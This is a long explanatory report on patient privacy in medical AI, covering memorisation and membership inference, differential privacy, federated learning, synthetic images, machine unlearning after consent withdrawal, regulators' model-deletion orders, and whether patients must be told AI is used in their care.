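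These comparisons need some care when patients have many records, because Knolle and colleagues scored each patient by their most exposed record, which gives someone with ten X-rays ten chances of a high score by luck. When Askari and Golnari assigned membership at random to measure the effect of luck, 99 per cent of patients scored below about 0.61, so luck cannot explain scores of 0.95.

### When a contributor returns as a patient

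Memorisation can also affect patients when no one attacks the model. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, trained models on patients' older heart recordings, chest X-rays and emergency records, then tested them on the same patients' later ones. Models trained on a patient's old records tended to shift their predictions towards that patient's earlier state of health. The shift was usually small, but for some records it exceeded 70 percentage points, and in one set of heart recordings it was still detectable more than 25 years later.

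Models trained on patients' old records more often missed new conditions when those patients returned. The same models were more accurate for patients whose health had not changed, so a hospital that tested a tool on its own former patients could overrate it. The number of extra missed diagnoses was modest, and the team simulated the diagnoses without doctors. The problem is still awkward for hospitals. Germany's breast screening programme, for example, uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it screens, and de-identification makes it hard to tell which returning women contributed.

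### Models trained on health records

Some models treat a patient's record as a sequence of diagnoses, tests and drugs, and predict what comes next. It is hard to tell whether such a model has memorised a patient's record or learned medicine. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with tuberculosis. A model should flag tuberculosis as possible in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but it should not predict the disease for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain just because that person had it in the training data.

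The team gave a model trained on records from the Boston hospital part of a patient's history and checked whether it predicted a sensitive diagnosis. Given only basic details such as age and sex, it never confidently predicted one. Given the first 50 codes in the record, it flagged 202 patients for a mental health condition, about 72 per cent of them correctly, but a doctor could also make good guesses from 50 entries. The team's most suspicious example was a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 per cent of its attempts. Falls are common among heavy drinkers, so even this prediction may reflect general medical knowledge.

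Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, found a better way to separate memorisation from medical prediction. They trained a model on 228,508 patients from the same hospital and added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Medical knowledge cannot predict a random label, so a model that recovers the labels better than chance must have memorised something about the patients. The AUC for recovering the labels was at most 0.549 for training patients and about 0.50 for others. A model deliberately trained for too long on only 1,000 patients recovered the labels almost perfectly.

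They also gave a model without these labels just enough of a patient's record to single out that patient, and counted how often it then produced a correct depression diagnosis. At its best stage of training, it did so in 16.4 per cent of attempts for patients in the training data and 16.8 per cent for others, so it revealed nothing extra about the patients it was trained on. This is reassuring for moderately sized models trained on large datasets, but much less so for a small hospital that trains on few patients. The result is also an average, and the diagnostic models show how an average can hide a few people at high risk.

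### Copies from image generators

An image generator can leak a patient's scan by reproducing it. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained generators on 242 CT scans of heart arteries, 904 knee MRI scans, 1,000 brain MRI scans and 10,000 X-rays. They used each generator to produce as many images as it had trained on, then used software to find copies, including rotated or flipped ones. On average, the generators reproduced 37.2 per cent of the training images, and 68.7 per cent of the images they produced were copies.

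The software made some mistakes, so two radiologists each checked 50 of the X-rays it had marked as copies. Both accepted 44, though most differed from the original in small details such as fine vessels. An attacker needs no prior information about anyone to obtain such a copy, but to identify the patient they would still need another image of that patient to match it with.

### Differential privacy

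Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the trained model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one patient is missing from D′. A training method M, which must include some randomness, is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of models it could produce,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At zero, the patient's data make no difference at all, and since this is true of every patient, the model learns nothing. Larger values allow more influence. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that break the limit, and developers often set it to about one divided by the number of records.

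Leaving δ aside, differential privacy ensures that seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a person was in the training data by at most e^ε. If the odds were even beforehand, the attacker's certainty afterwards is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This is about 73 per cent when ε is 1 and about 99.97 per cent when ε is 8, so at the higher value the bound rules out very little.

| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
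|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 16.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

These are upper limits for the strongest possible attacker, and real attacks usually fall well short of them. A developer who picks ε = 8 may therefore still get useful protection in practice, but can't prove it from the definition of differential privacy.

The usual way to train with differential privacy changes how each patient's data affect the parameters. In ordinary training, the program works out for each example in a small batch which way to move the parameters, a list of numbers called the gradient. It averages the gradients and takes a step. In private training, it first shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length C, which is called clipping. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is. The program then adds random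 noise in proportion to C and takes the step:

step direction = (1/B) × [ Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

where B is the batch size and gᵢ is the gradient for example i. Clipping limits what any one example can contribute, and the noise hides what remains. Every step uses up some privacy, so the program keeps a running total and reports the final ε.

The strength of the guarantee depends on whether one "person" in the definition means a record or a patient. If a patient contributes ten X-rays and the developer protects each record at ε = 1, the guarantee for the patient is only ε = 10. In the study of returning patients, memorised data still altered many predictions when each record was protected at ε = 1. Protecting each patient instead almost eliminated the problem. It affected at most two later records in the smaller set of heart recordings, even at an ε of 1,000, and none in the larger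 set.

### The cost in accuracy

Clipping and noise make a model less accurate. In published chest X-ray experiments, models have typically lost a few hundredths of diagnostic AUC at an ε of about 8, and more at lower values. The loss depends heavily on the model. In income-prediction results reproduced in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026), setting ε to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 84.1 to 84.0 per cent for a neural network, but from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent for a simpler statistical model.

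Developers can reduce the performance lost to privacy protection by first training on other data that need no protection. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compares several starting points for private chest X-ray models and finds that the kind of images used in this earlier training matters more than the training method. The loss measured for returning patients is probably also an overestimate, because Knolle and colleagues protected patients by keeping only one record for each.

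Small groups usually lose more accuracy. Their gradients are more often unusual, so clipping shrinks them more, and the noise is as large for a group of 100 patients as for one of 10,000. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* gives a lower limit on the resulting unfairness. The limit is proportional to 1/(ε√(np)), where n is the number of people in the data and p is the group's share. It is five times as high for a group that makes up 2 per cent of patients as for one that makes up half, and halving ε doubles it for both. The formula shows how the problem scales but doesn't predict the loss for a particular hospital.

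Measurements for small groups are scarce. According to *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, most fairness studies test only one level of privacy, which makes it hard to see how the gaps between groups grow as ε falls. Hospitals that adopt differential privacy face a difficult choice, because the patients who most need its protection are often those whose diagnoses it harms most. Adding more patients from these groups would reduce both the privacy risk and the harm to diagnosis. Few hospitals face this choice for now, since they have not widely adopted differential privacy, as Knolle told Physics World in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

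Training with differential privacy protects only the data used in that training, so it doesn't protect images that a hospital publishes separately. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues retrained the last part of a public model in several ways, and none of these changes made the model less useful for matching published X-rays to written reports.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model while the raw data stay at each of them. A round of training goes as follows:

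1. A central server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains it for a short time on its own patients, which changes the parameters.
3. Each hospital sends back the changes, called an update, and usually the number of patients it used.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and applies the result to the model.

Suppose three hospitals of equal size propose to change one parameter by +0.4, +0.1 and −0.2. The server changes it by their average, +0.1. This process repeats, often hundreds of times. No scan or report leaves any hospital, which avoids much of the legal difficulty of sharing records.

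Updates can still reveal patients' data because they are calculated from it. Suppose a hospital computes an update from a single image, and the network's first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight, then adds a constant. The change to each weight equals some number d times the pixel's value, and the change to the constant equals d, so dividing the first change by the second gives the pixel. Most networks for images are more complicated, so an attacker starts with a random image, calculates the update it would produce, and alters the image until that update matches the real one. This is much harder when an update covers many patients and several passes through the data.

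Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the server. Every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the example, suppose the first and second hospitals share the number 7, the first and third share 3, and the second and third share 5. The first sends 0.4 + 7 + 3 = 10.4, the second sends 0.1 − 7 + 5 = −1.9, and the third sends −0.2 − 3 − 5 = −8.2. The server can't work out a hospital's update from its message alone, but the three messages add up to 0.3, which the server divides by three to get the correct average, 0.1.

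With secure aggregation, the server still learns the sum of the hospitals' updates, and if only two hospitals take part, either one can subtract its own update to find the other's. The server also can't inspect an individual hospital's update for mistakes or sabotage. Neither federated learning nor secure aggregation limits what the finished model reveals, and Knolle and colleagues point out that federated learning does not defend against the membership attacks they tested. Differential privacy does limit what the model reveals, and hospitals can combine it with both methods.

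Lee and Kim argue that federated learning also requires every hospital to keep pace with the training rounds, and that small hospitals often can't afford the computers it needs. If small hospitals drop out, their patients will be missing from the training data, much like patients whom consent forms don't reach.

### Secure environments

Secure environments, such as those planned for the European Health Data Space, stop developers from copying the raw records, but their weak point is the trained model, which developers normally want to take away. Checking the output files for names or images will not find a patient memorised in millions of parameters. The operator can test the model with membership attacks before releasing it, require private training, or keep the model inside and let hospitals send it scans. An attacker could still query a model kept inside, and the attacks studied by Knolle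 and colleagues require only one query per record. The Technical University of Munich, where the team is based, reports that the researchers want developers to assess the risk to individual patients before release and to control access strictly (TUM, 2026).

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records or images that a model generates after training on real ones. Although no published image belongs to a real patient, synthetic images may still reveal patient data, because training a generator involves no rule against copying. The most common kind of generator, a diffusion model, learns to remove noise from training images. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) describes theoretical work showing that, with a large enough model, the best solution to this task approaches the training images themselves.

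Scardace and colleagues list small or uniform datasets, duplicate images, large models and long training as risk factors for copying, and they note that generators are more likely to copy images from rare classes. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models for Brain MRI* (2025) adds very specific captions to the list. Even careful de-identification may contribute. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) links copying in chest X-ray generators to traces of de-identification in the text describing the images, such as the underscores in the Boston reports.

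Training on more data reduces the share of patients whose images are copied, but not necessarily the number. When Dar and colleagues raised the X-ray training set from 5,000 to 20,000 images and showed each image equally often, the number copied rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. Randomly flipping and slightly rotating the images during training helped much more, cutting the share of X-rays copied from 32.6 to 5.6 per cent with some loss of image quality. Most of the remaining 5.6 per cent may be false alarms, because the detection software also reported 5.9 per cent of X-rays as copied when the generator had not been trained on them.

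A hospital can compare every synthetic image with the training images and delete close matches. This is a sensible precaution, but it finds only visible copies, and the remaining images may still reveal who was in the training set. It also works better for a fixed collection of images than for a published generator, because anyone can run the generator until it produces a copy that the hospital never checked. Training the generator with differential privacy gives a real privacy guarantee but somewhat reduces image quality.

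### What each method covers

| Method | Protects against | Does not protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Inferring membership or extracting a patient's data from the model, up to the limit set by ε | Leaks of the original data; matching of published images; weak limits when ε is large or applies per record |
| Federated learning | Copying of raw data to a central site | Reconstruction from updates; attacks on the finished model |
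| Secure aggregation | The server seeing one hospital's update | Leaks from the total; attacks on the finished model |
| Secure environment | Copying of raw data by the developer | Traces in a model that leaves the environment |
| Synthetic data | Direct publication of real records | Copies of training images; membership inference |

The methods work best together. Hospitals could cover most of the gaps in the table by training a model across several secure environments with secure aggregation and private training. None of these methods solves the separate problem of removing a patient's data from a trained model.

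### When a model counts as anonymous

In Europe, data protection law applies to a trained model if it still contains personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, adopted an opinion stating that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is.

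Under the Board's test, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They can look at how the developer chose and reduced the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction. A developer that can't document this will have difficulty showing that its model is anonymous.

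The choice of measurement could therefore decide the outcome. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) says that measuring how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate fits the legal standard, because it shows whether someone can single out a person. An average AUC near 0.5 would be poor evidence, because many patients could still be highly exposed. A developer could make a stronger case with a low ε for each patient or attack results for individual patients. It could also argue that an attack requiring the patient's scan is not a means reasonably likely to be used. The Board set no numerical limit, so that argument may succeed for a general chest X-ray model. It should be harder to accept for a model trained only on patients with one disease.

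## Withdrawing data after a model has been trained

Suppose a patient lets a hospital reuse her chest X-ray, then changes her mind two years later. If the X-ray is still only in the hospital's archive, one database entry can stop it from being reused. But by then a company may have trained a model on it and sold the tool to 50 hospitals, and deleting the image would not change the model.

### How far a withdrawal reaches

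If a patient withdraws before her images are extracted for the dataset, the withdrawal is fully effective, because the extraction program can skip them. Consent forms and opt-out schemes usually provide for at least this.

Thorough de-identification makes withdrawal harder. A hospital can delete a patient's X-ray from a dataset only if it still has the list that matches codes to patients. If it destroyed the list to protect patients' identities, it can't tell which X-ray to delete. Under the GDPR, an organisation that can't identify the people in its data generally doesn't have to act on requests for erasure.

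If the hospital can find the X-ray, the patient's rights depend on the law the hospital relied on to use it. Under the GDPR she can withdraw consent at any time, but earlier uses remain lawful. She can also demand erasure if the hospital has no other legal basis for keeping the data, unless erasure would seriously impair research. Many European projects never relied on consent, and in those she may only have a right to object. In the United States she can revoke a HIPAA authorisation in writing, except where the hospital has already acted on it.

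Other organisations may hold copies too. If a hospital erases data, the GDPR requires it to tell everyone it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Nobody can trace everyone who downloaded an open dataset such as ChestX-ray14.

It is unclear whether the right to erasure extends to a trained model. Chen, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records*, assume that it does. Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*, call the point legally untested, though the UK data protection regulator has noted that people's rights may apply to personal data inside a model. The opt-out in the European Health Data Space covers only future use. Porter and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of tracing one person's contribution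 to a finished model.

Data is hardest to remove from models in commercial products. A hospital that uses a supplier's online tool cannot access the model's parameters and must rely on the supplier's assurances. If the supplier adapted a general model to medicine, removal affects only what the model learned during the adaptation. Tools that look up patient documents each time they answer are easier to correct, because deleting the document removes most of the data, although logs may keep a copy. Porter and colleagues found no concrete standard in either the EU's AI Act or FDA guidance for showing that a removal has worked.

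### Retraining all or part of a model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives the strictest definition. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so the same data can produce many different models. For a training method A, removal method U, dataset D and withdrawn record x, removal is exact when U(A(D), x) has the same probability distribution as A(D without x).

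Full retraining automatically meets this definition, because the developer deletes the record and trains the model again from scratch. For a large model, this can take days or weeks.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed arranging the training so that each record affects only part of the model. The developer divides the data into groups called shards and trains a separate model on each. To analyze a new scan, the developer runs it through all the models and takes the majority answer. The developer also cuts each shard into slices and trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, saving a copy of the model at each stage. If a patient in the third slice withdraws, the developer goes back to the copy of that shard's model saved after the second slice and resumes training without her data.

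If a model trains on 100,000 scans from 100,000 patients in ten passes, full retraining processes about a million scans. With 20 shards, the developer retrains only on the 5,000 scans in the patient's shard, or 50,000 over ten passes. The shard can also be divided into four slices and trained in four stages, each adding a slice and making four passes over all the slices added so far. The stages process 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 scans, again 50,000 in all. A withdrawal from the first slice means repeating every stage, but one from the last slice means repeating only the final 20,000 scans. The average over the four slices is 37,500.

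| Method | Scans processed for one withdrawal | Time, if full training takes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 1,000,000 | 7 days |
| 20 shards | 50,000 | 8.4 hours |
| 20 shards of 4 slices | 37,500 on average | 6.3 hours |

The saving shrinks quickly as withdrawals accumulate. If K records leave at once from S shards, the developer must retrain on an expected share of about 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K of the data. With 20 shards, that is 40 per cent for ten records and 95 per cent for 60. A single patient could have ten X-rays scattered across the shards, so developers need to keep each patient's records in one shard. *Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI* (2025) criticises existing methods for overlooking how studies are grouped by patient and patients by institution.

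A developer could also retrain the whole model every three months without the data of patients who had withdrawn. If 100 patients withdrew in that time, retraining would take under two hours of computing per patient, less than with shards and slices. The disadvantage is the delay, since the GDPR normally allows a month to respond to a request.

Splitting the data can also make a tool less accurate, because each model is trained on fewer examples. Bourtoule and colleagues lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on simple tasks with 20 shards, but about 16 points on average when sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Starting from a model trained on other images made the loss much smaller. Rare cases are a particular problem in medicine. If only nine patients from a small group have a certain finding, at least 11 of the 20 models will be trained without any of them.

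### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model without retraining it from scratch, often within hours. The simplest version, gradient ascent, changes the parameters to increase the model's error on the withdrawn records. Other versions also train on the remaining patients' records to limit the damage to the model's performance. One of these, SCRUB, trains the model to match the original model's outputs on the remaining records and diverge from them on the withdrawn ones.

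The best check on approximate unlearning is to compare the model with a fully retrained one, but a developer who could retrain fully wouldn't need the approximation, so most would have to rely on indirect checks. *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025), which covers eye photographs and MRI scans, measures accuracy on the withdrawn and the remaining data and runs a membership inference attack. Chen and colleagues also try to reconstruct the withdrawn records from the model. They treat an attack AUC far below 0.5 as a failure too, because unusually poor performance on someone's record also reveals that it was in the original training data.

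Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026), in *REMEDI*, tested data removal on models that predict ten common diagnoses from the notes of intensive-care patients in Boston. They trained on 30,257 records and removed between 64 and 1,513. The table shows one model's results after the removal of 128 records, half of which resembled records that stayed. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of diagnoses the model finds with the share of its predictions that are right. An attack score of 0 means the attacker did no better than guessing.

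| Model | F1, new patients | F1, withdrawn records | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Fully retrained | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on remaining records | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| SCRUB | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

Gradient ascent ruined the model. Sharma and colleagues judge SCRUB the best method overall, but after SCRUB the model scored slightly higher on the withdrawn records than the original model had, which is hard to reconcile with forgetting them. The attack used to check for forgetting was also too weak to be useful. It could barely detect the records in the original model, so a developer who had removed nothing would have passed.

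A stronger membership attack might not settle whether a model has forgotten a withdrawn record. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, prove that a failed attack does not show forgetting. The model's representations of withdrawn records still differ from those of records it never saw, and the usual attacks miss the difference. The paper concludes that audits based on these attacks systematically overstate how much a model has forgotten.

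Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *AMNESIA*, trained a language model on 8,820 published patient notes and on questions about them, then tried to make it forget 5 to 25 per cent of the patients. When they picked the patients at random, two of the four methods removed almost nothing, whatever the share of patients. A third made the model forget the patients by reducing it to repeating itself. The fourth worked for up to 15 per cent of patients, but above that the model broke down as well. Some of the apparent forgetting was superficial, because the model still revealed information when asked new questions about the same patients. Removing patients who shared a disease made the model's answers about other patients with that disease worse.

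Removing patients' data from a trained model can harm some groups more than others. Chen and colleagues removed 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the records from models that predict Covid-19, shock or death in hospital. The standard methods widened the gaps in performance between ethnic groups and between hospitals. The team's own method calculates the change that would remove the records' influence, then leaves out any part of it that would alter the model's accuracy on the remaining patients or the gaps between groups. It removed the records' influence more effectively than the standard methods and narrowed the gaps.

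Results are better on simpler tasks. In *Análise de Desaprendizado de Máquina em Modelos de Classificação de Imagens Médicas*, Falcao and Cordeiro (2025) found that a method called SalUn came close to full retraining on three standard collections of medical images. But Sharma, Davoudi and Chen and their colleagues all removed dozens of records or more at a time, so their results don't show how well a developer could remove a single patient. Porter and colleagues think approximate methods may be inadequate when a patient has withdrawn consent, and that the developer may have to retrain or retire the model.

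### Tracing consent for old images

Some patient images were in circulation long before anyone considered training AI on them. *Pediatric Clinical Images Without Consent* (Bujek, 2026), a proposal in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, describes a medical professional who in 2023 recognised childhood photographs of himself in teaching materials. Polish hospitals had taken the photographs during his care, and the images had since appeared in more than 40 editions and reprints of textbooks, as well as in slides, e-books and online repositories. Some showed children's faces and intimate areas, and Bujek found no evidence of consent. The Polish Patient Rights Ombudsman confirmed in August 2025 that the violations were continuing, but the images were still available in 2026.

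Bujek proposes duties for the organisations that handle a patient's image at each stage of its use. Hospitals would ask for consent to publication separately from consent to treatment and keep proof of it for the long term. Publishers would verify that consent before every new edition. Repositories would attach the image's origin and consent status to the file, and universities would periodically review their old archives. If a patient withdrew consent, regulators would coordinate the image's removal across hospitals, publishers, libraries and online platforms.

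The case shows that a ruling against the use of an image may not get it removed, but Bujek does not estimate how common such cases are. Bujek warns that developers could collect images like these from the web to train AI, though there is no evidence that anyone did so with these. Consent information attached to a file is lost when someone scans a printed copy. The scheme also needs a lasting link between each image and a person, which hospitals normally try to remove. Bujek does not say what a developer should do with a model already trained on a withdrawn image.

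### Orders to delete models

Regulators can order a company to destroy both improperly obtained data and the models built from it, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, has used it most. According to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms in 2019, and later made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition technology. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that an order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid covered models derived from customers' photos and videos.

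At least one order concerned health data. In March 2022 the FTC announced a settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The app had collected children's weight, food intake and activity without their parents' permission. The company had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from them and pay $1.5 million. But the FTC didn't allege that Kurbo had trained any algorithm on the data, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes. The law firm Taylor English describes another order requiring a health technology company to delete data collected for advertising and limiting the use of customers' data in machine learning. None of these orders removed a diagnostic tool trained on hospital records.

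The FTC may now order deletion less often. Its March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid required none, although OkCupid had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train facial recognition. In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) report that FTC commissioner Mark Meador said deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, then deleted three million photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Companies can therefore delete models voluntarily, but these models had existed for up to 12 years by then.

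### Whether withdrawal should reach the model

The main argument for limiting withdrawal to future use is that other patients depend on the model. Approximate removal of a record can make the model worse, and a fully retrained model must be tested before hospitals rely on it. One record usually has little effect on a large model, so the patient may gain almost nothing from its removal. Similarly, researchers don't recalculate a published average when a participant leaves. Developers can also explain the limit in advance. *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation* recommends that consent forms at least guarantee removal from future retraining and state that the existing model may still reflect the patient's data.

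The comparison with a published average is weak, because an average of thousands of people reveals almost nothing about any one of them, while a model can memorise a few patients in detail. The company also keeps earning money from the model. Some people object to the use itself, whatever the privacy risk. Porter and colleagues give the example of an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander community that withdraws its approval for a diabetes model trained on its data. A withdrawal rule that covers only future use gives developers a reason to train quickly, since patients lose most of their control once training ends.

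A time limit would meet much of the objection. Developers already replace many models regularly, so a consent form could promise that the next version will leave out everyone who has withdrawn and that the company will retire the old version by a fixed date. This is much easier to verify than approximate unlearning, because an auditor can check the list of training records. Waiting for the next version is harder to justify when the developer had no right to the data, or when the model covers so few patients, or such a sensitive disease, that simply being in the training data reveals a lot about a patient. Models trained on few patients are also usually the quickest to retrain, so the expense of retraining is a weak reason for delay.

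## Telling patients that AI is used in their care

A patient who keeps her X-ray out of every training set may still have it read by a radiologist using AI. Her hospital could have up to four duties towards her. A duty to notify means telling her that AI is used in her care, for example in the appointment letter. A duty to explain means telling her what the software does, how often it makes mistakes and who checks it. A duty to ask for consent means getting her agreement before using the software. A duty to offer refusal means letting her say no and have a radiologist read the scan without AI.

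Consent is the most demanding duty because a patient can't properly agree to something unless she has been told about it and can refuse it. A hospital can let patients refuse without collecting signatures. An argument for notifying patients may therefore fall well short of justifying a consent requirement.

### AI as one tool among many

In some American states doctors must tell patients what a reasonable doctor would tell them, and in others what a reasonable patient would consider significant, according to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Harvard law professor Cohen (2020) applied both tests to the case of a man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends surgery because software suggested it, and concluded that the doctor would generally not break the law by not mentioning the software.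 On this view, software is another input like the half-remembered lectures, journal articles and results of their last 30 patients that doctors already draw on, which the law doesn't expect them to list.

Cohen found a few situations in which a patient would have a better claim. A doctor who falsely denies using AI when the patient asks could be liable. A doctor who automatically adopts the software's answer could perhaps be liable too, because courts have ruled against surgeons who let someone else operate without the patient's consent. A hospital that buys the software to save money resembles a doctor with an undisclosed financial interest. The software's opacity is a weaker ground for a claim. Doctors recommend aspirin without disclosing that they don't know how it works, and Cohen thinks it matters more whether they have good reason, such as an FDA review, to believe that a tool works.

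The comparison with journal articles is imperfect, because a doctor decides whether an article applies to the patient, whereas a scan-reading tool gives an answer about that patient's own scan. But *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) points out that automatic readers of heart recordings do this too, and that doctors don't usually mention them. AI may differ in how patients regard it. In surveys the paper cites, 60 per cent of American adults would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI, and 63 per cent said it was very true that they would want to know about its use in their care.

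Doctors should at least answer patients' questions about AI honestly. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* bases this duty on truthfulness and sees no need for a new model of consent, but it concedes that a patient who dislikes AI may never think to ask about it. The duty therefore mainly helps patients who already suspect that AI is used in their care.

### Risk, autonomy and trust

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, goes further than Cohen and rejects any ethical duty to tell patients about AI that supports a doctor's decisions. One argument for such a duty is based on the risks of AI tools, which often work less well in a new hospital and may be less accurate for some ethnic groups. Doctors also tend to check automatic systems less carefully over time. Hatherley replies that a hospital should fix a tool with serious risks, give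 it a very small role or not use it, and that telling the patient would shift responsibility onto her. Hatherley also sees a double standard, since nobody expects doctors to disclose their own biases.

This argument holds for dangerous tools, but testing doesn't remove every error from a good one. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* points out that a patient who knows about the AI can ask informed questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that nobody would otherwise notice. The double standard is also less clear than it looks, because patients know that doctors make mistakes but can't allow for software they have never heard of. *Race in the Machine* argues that it is a racial injustice not to tell people of colour that a technology likely to reflect past unequal treatment is managing their health. A bare notice would do little about that, because the patient would need an explanation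 of how well the tool works for people like her.

Hatherley's more serious worry is that hospitals and developers will use disclosure to protect themselves when a tool harms someone. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes the kind of form that would make this easy, a long document that patients sign before treatment but rarely read. Patients who refuse to sign must go without care at that clinic. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by stating that a notice never lowers anyone's liability.

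The argument from autonomy is that software can have built-in values that the patient doesn't share. Hatherley's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which favoured treatments that prolong life over those that preserve its quality. Hatherley answers that textbooks contain values too, and that no harm follows as long as the doctor knows which values the software favours and still discusses the options. That condition is hard to meet, and a doctor who doesn't know the software's values can't correct for them. Even then, a notice that "AI was used" wouldn't help the patient much. Telling her that the recommendation puts a longer life ahead of fewer side effects would be more useful.

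Another reason to tell patients about AI is to maintain their trust. In the *American Journal of Bioethics* editorial *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency*, Ellertson and Sharp (2025) warn that patients may see secrecy as disrespectful, arrogant or self-interested. However, the notice itself may reduce trust, and researchers can test whether it does.

### The right to refuse

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed in 2020 that patients have a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. In Hatherley's account, the weak version of this right covers only decisions that AI makes by itself. The strong version covers any involvement of AI, so it would require hospitals to notify patients even when a doctor decides. Ploug and Holm base the right to refuse on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as a few companies monopolising diagnosis or AI taking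 control of important institutions. They count a concern as rational if it is consistent and fits both the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgement of informed people.

Hatherley objects that this principle would let patients refuse far too much. Many people have rational concerns about managed care, in which American insurers control costs by influencing treatment, but they have no right to refuse it. A hospital would also have to run two services, one with AI and one without, which becomes impractical once manufacturers build AI into scanners. Ploug and Holm accept that in such cases patients might only be able to demand that less AI be used, which weakens the principle.

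A narrower right to refuse AI avoids most of these problems. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends respecting a refusal when a clinically reasonable alternative exists, without unjustified delay or worse care. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, which deals with the large language models behind chatbots, suggests that the doctor ask what the patient objects to, say which parts of her care involve a model, work out which of those are avoidable, and explain the consequences, such as a slower review of her records. This narrower right doesn't require the hospital to maintain a complete service without AI.

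Patients have little legal support for even a narrow right to refuse AI in their care. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* finds that neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognises a patient's right to refuse automated medical decisions. In the UK, a patient may refuse treatment for any reason, but *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* finds it less clear whether she could stop a laboratory from analysing her tissue slides with AI, because doctors normally decide how to process samples.

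### What patients and doctors report

Many patients don't know whether AI is used in their care. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. It asked whether, to their knowledge, any doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care. Sixteen per cent said yes, 37 per cent said no and 46 per cent were not sure. Of the 607 people who said yes, only 22 per cent understood very or extremely well how the provider had used it.

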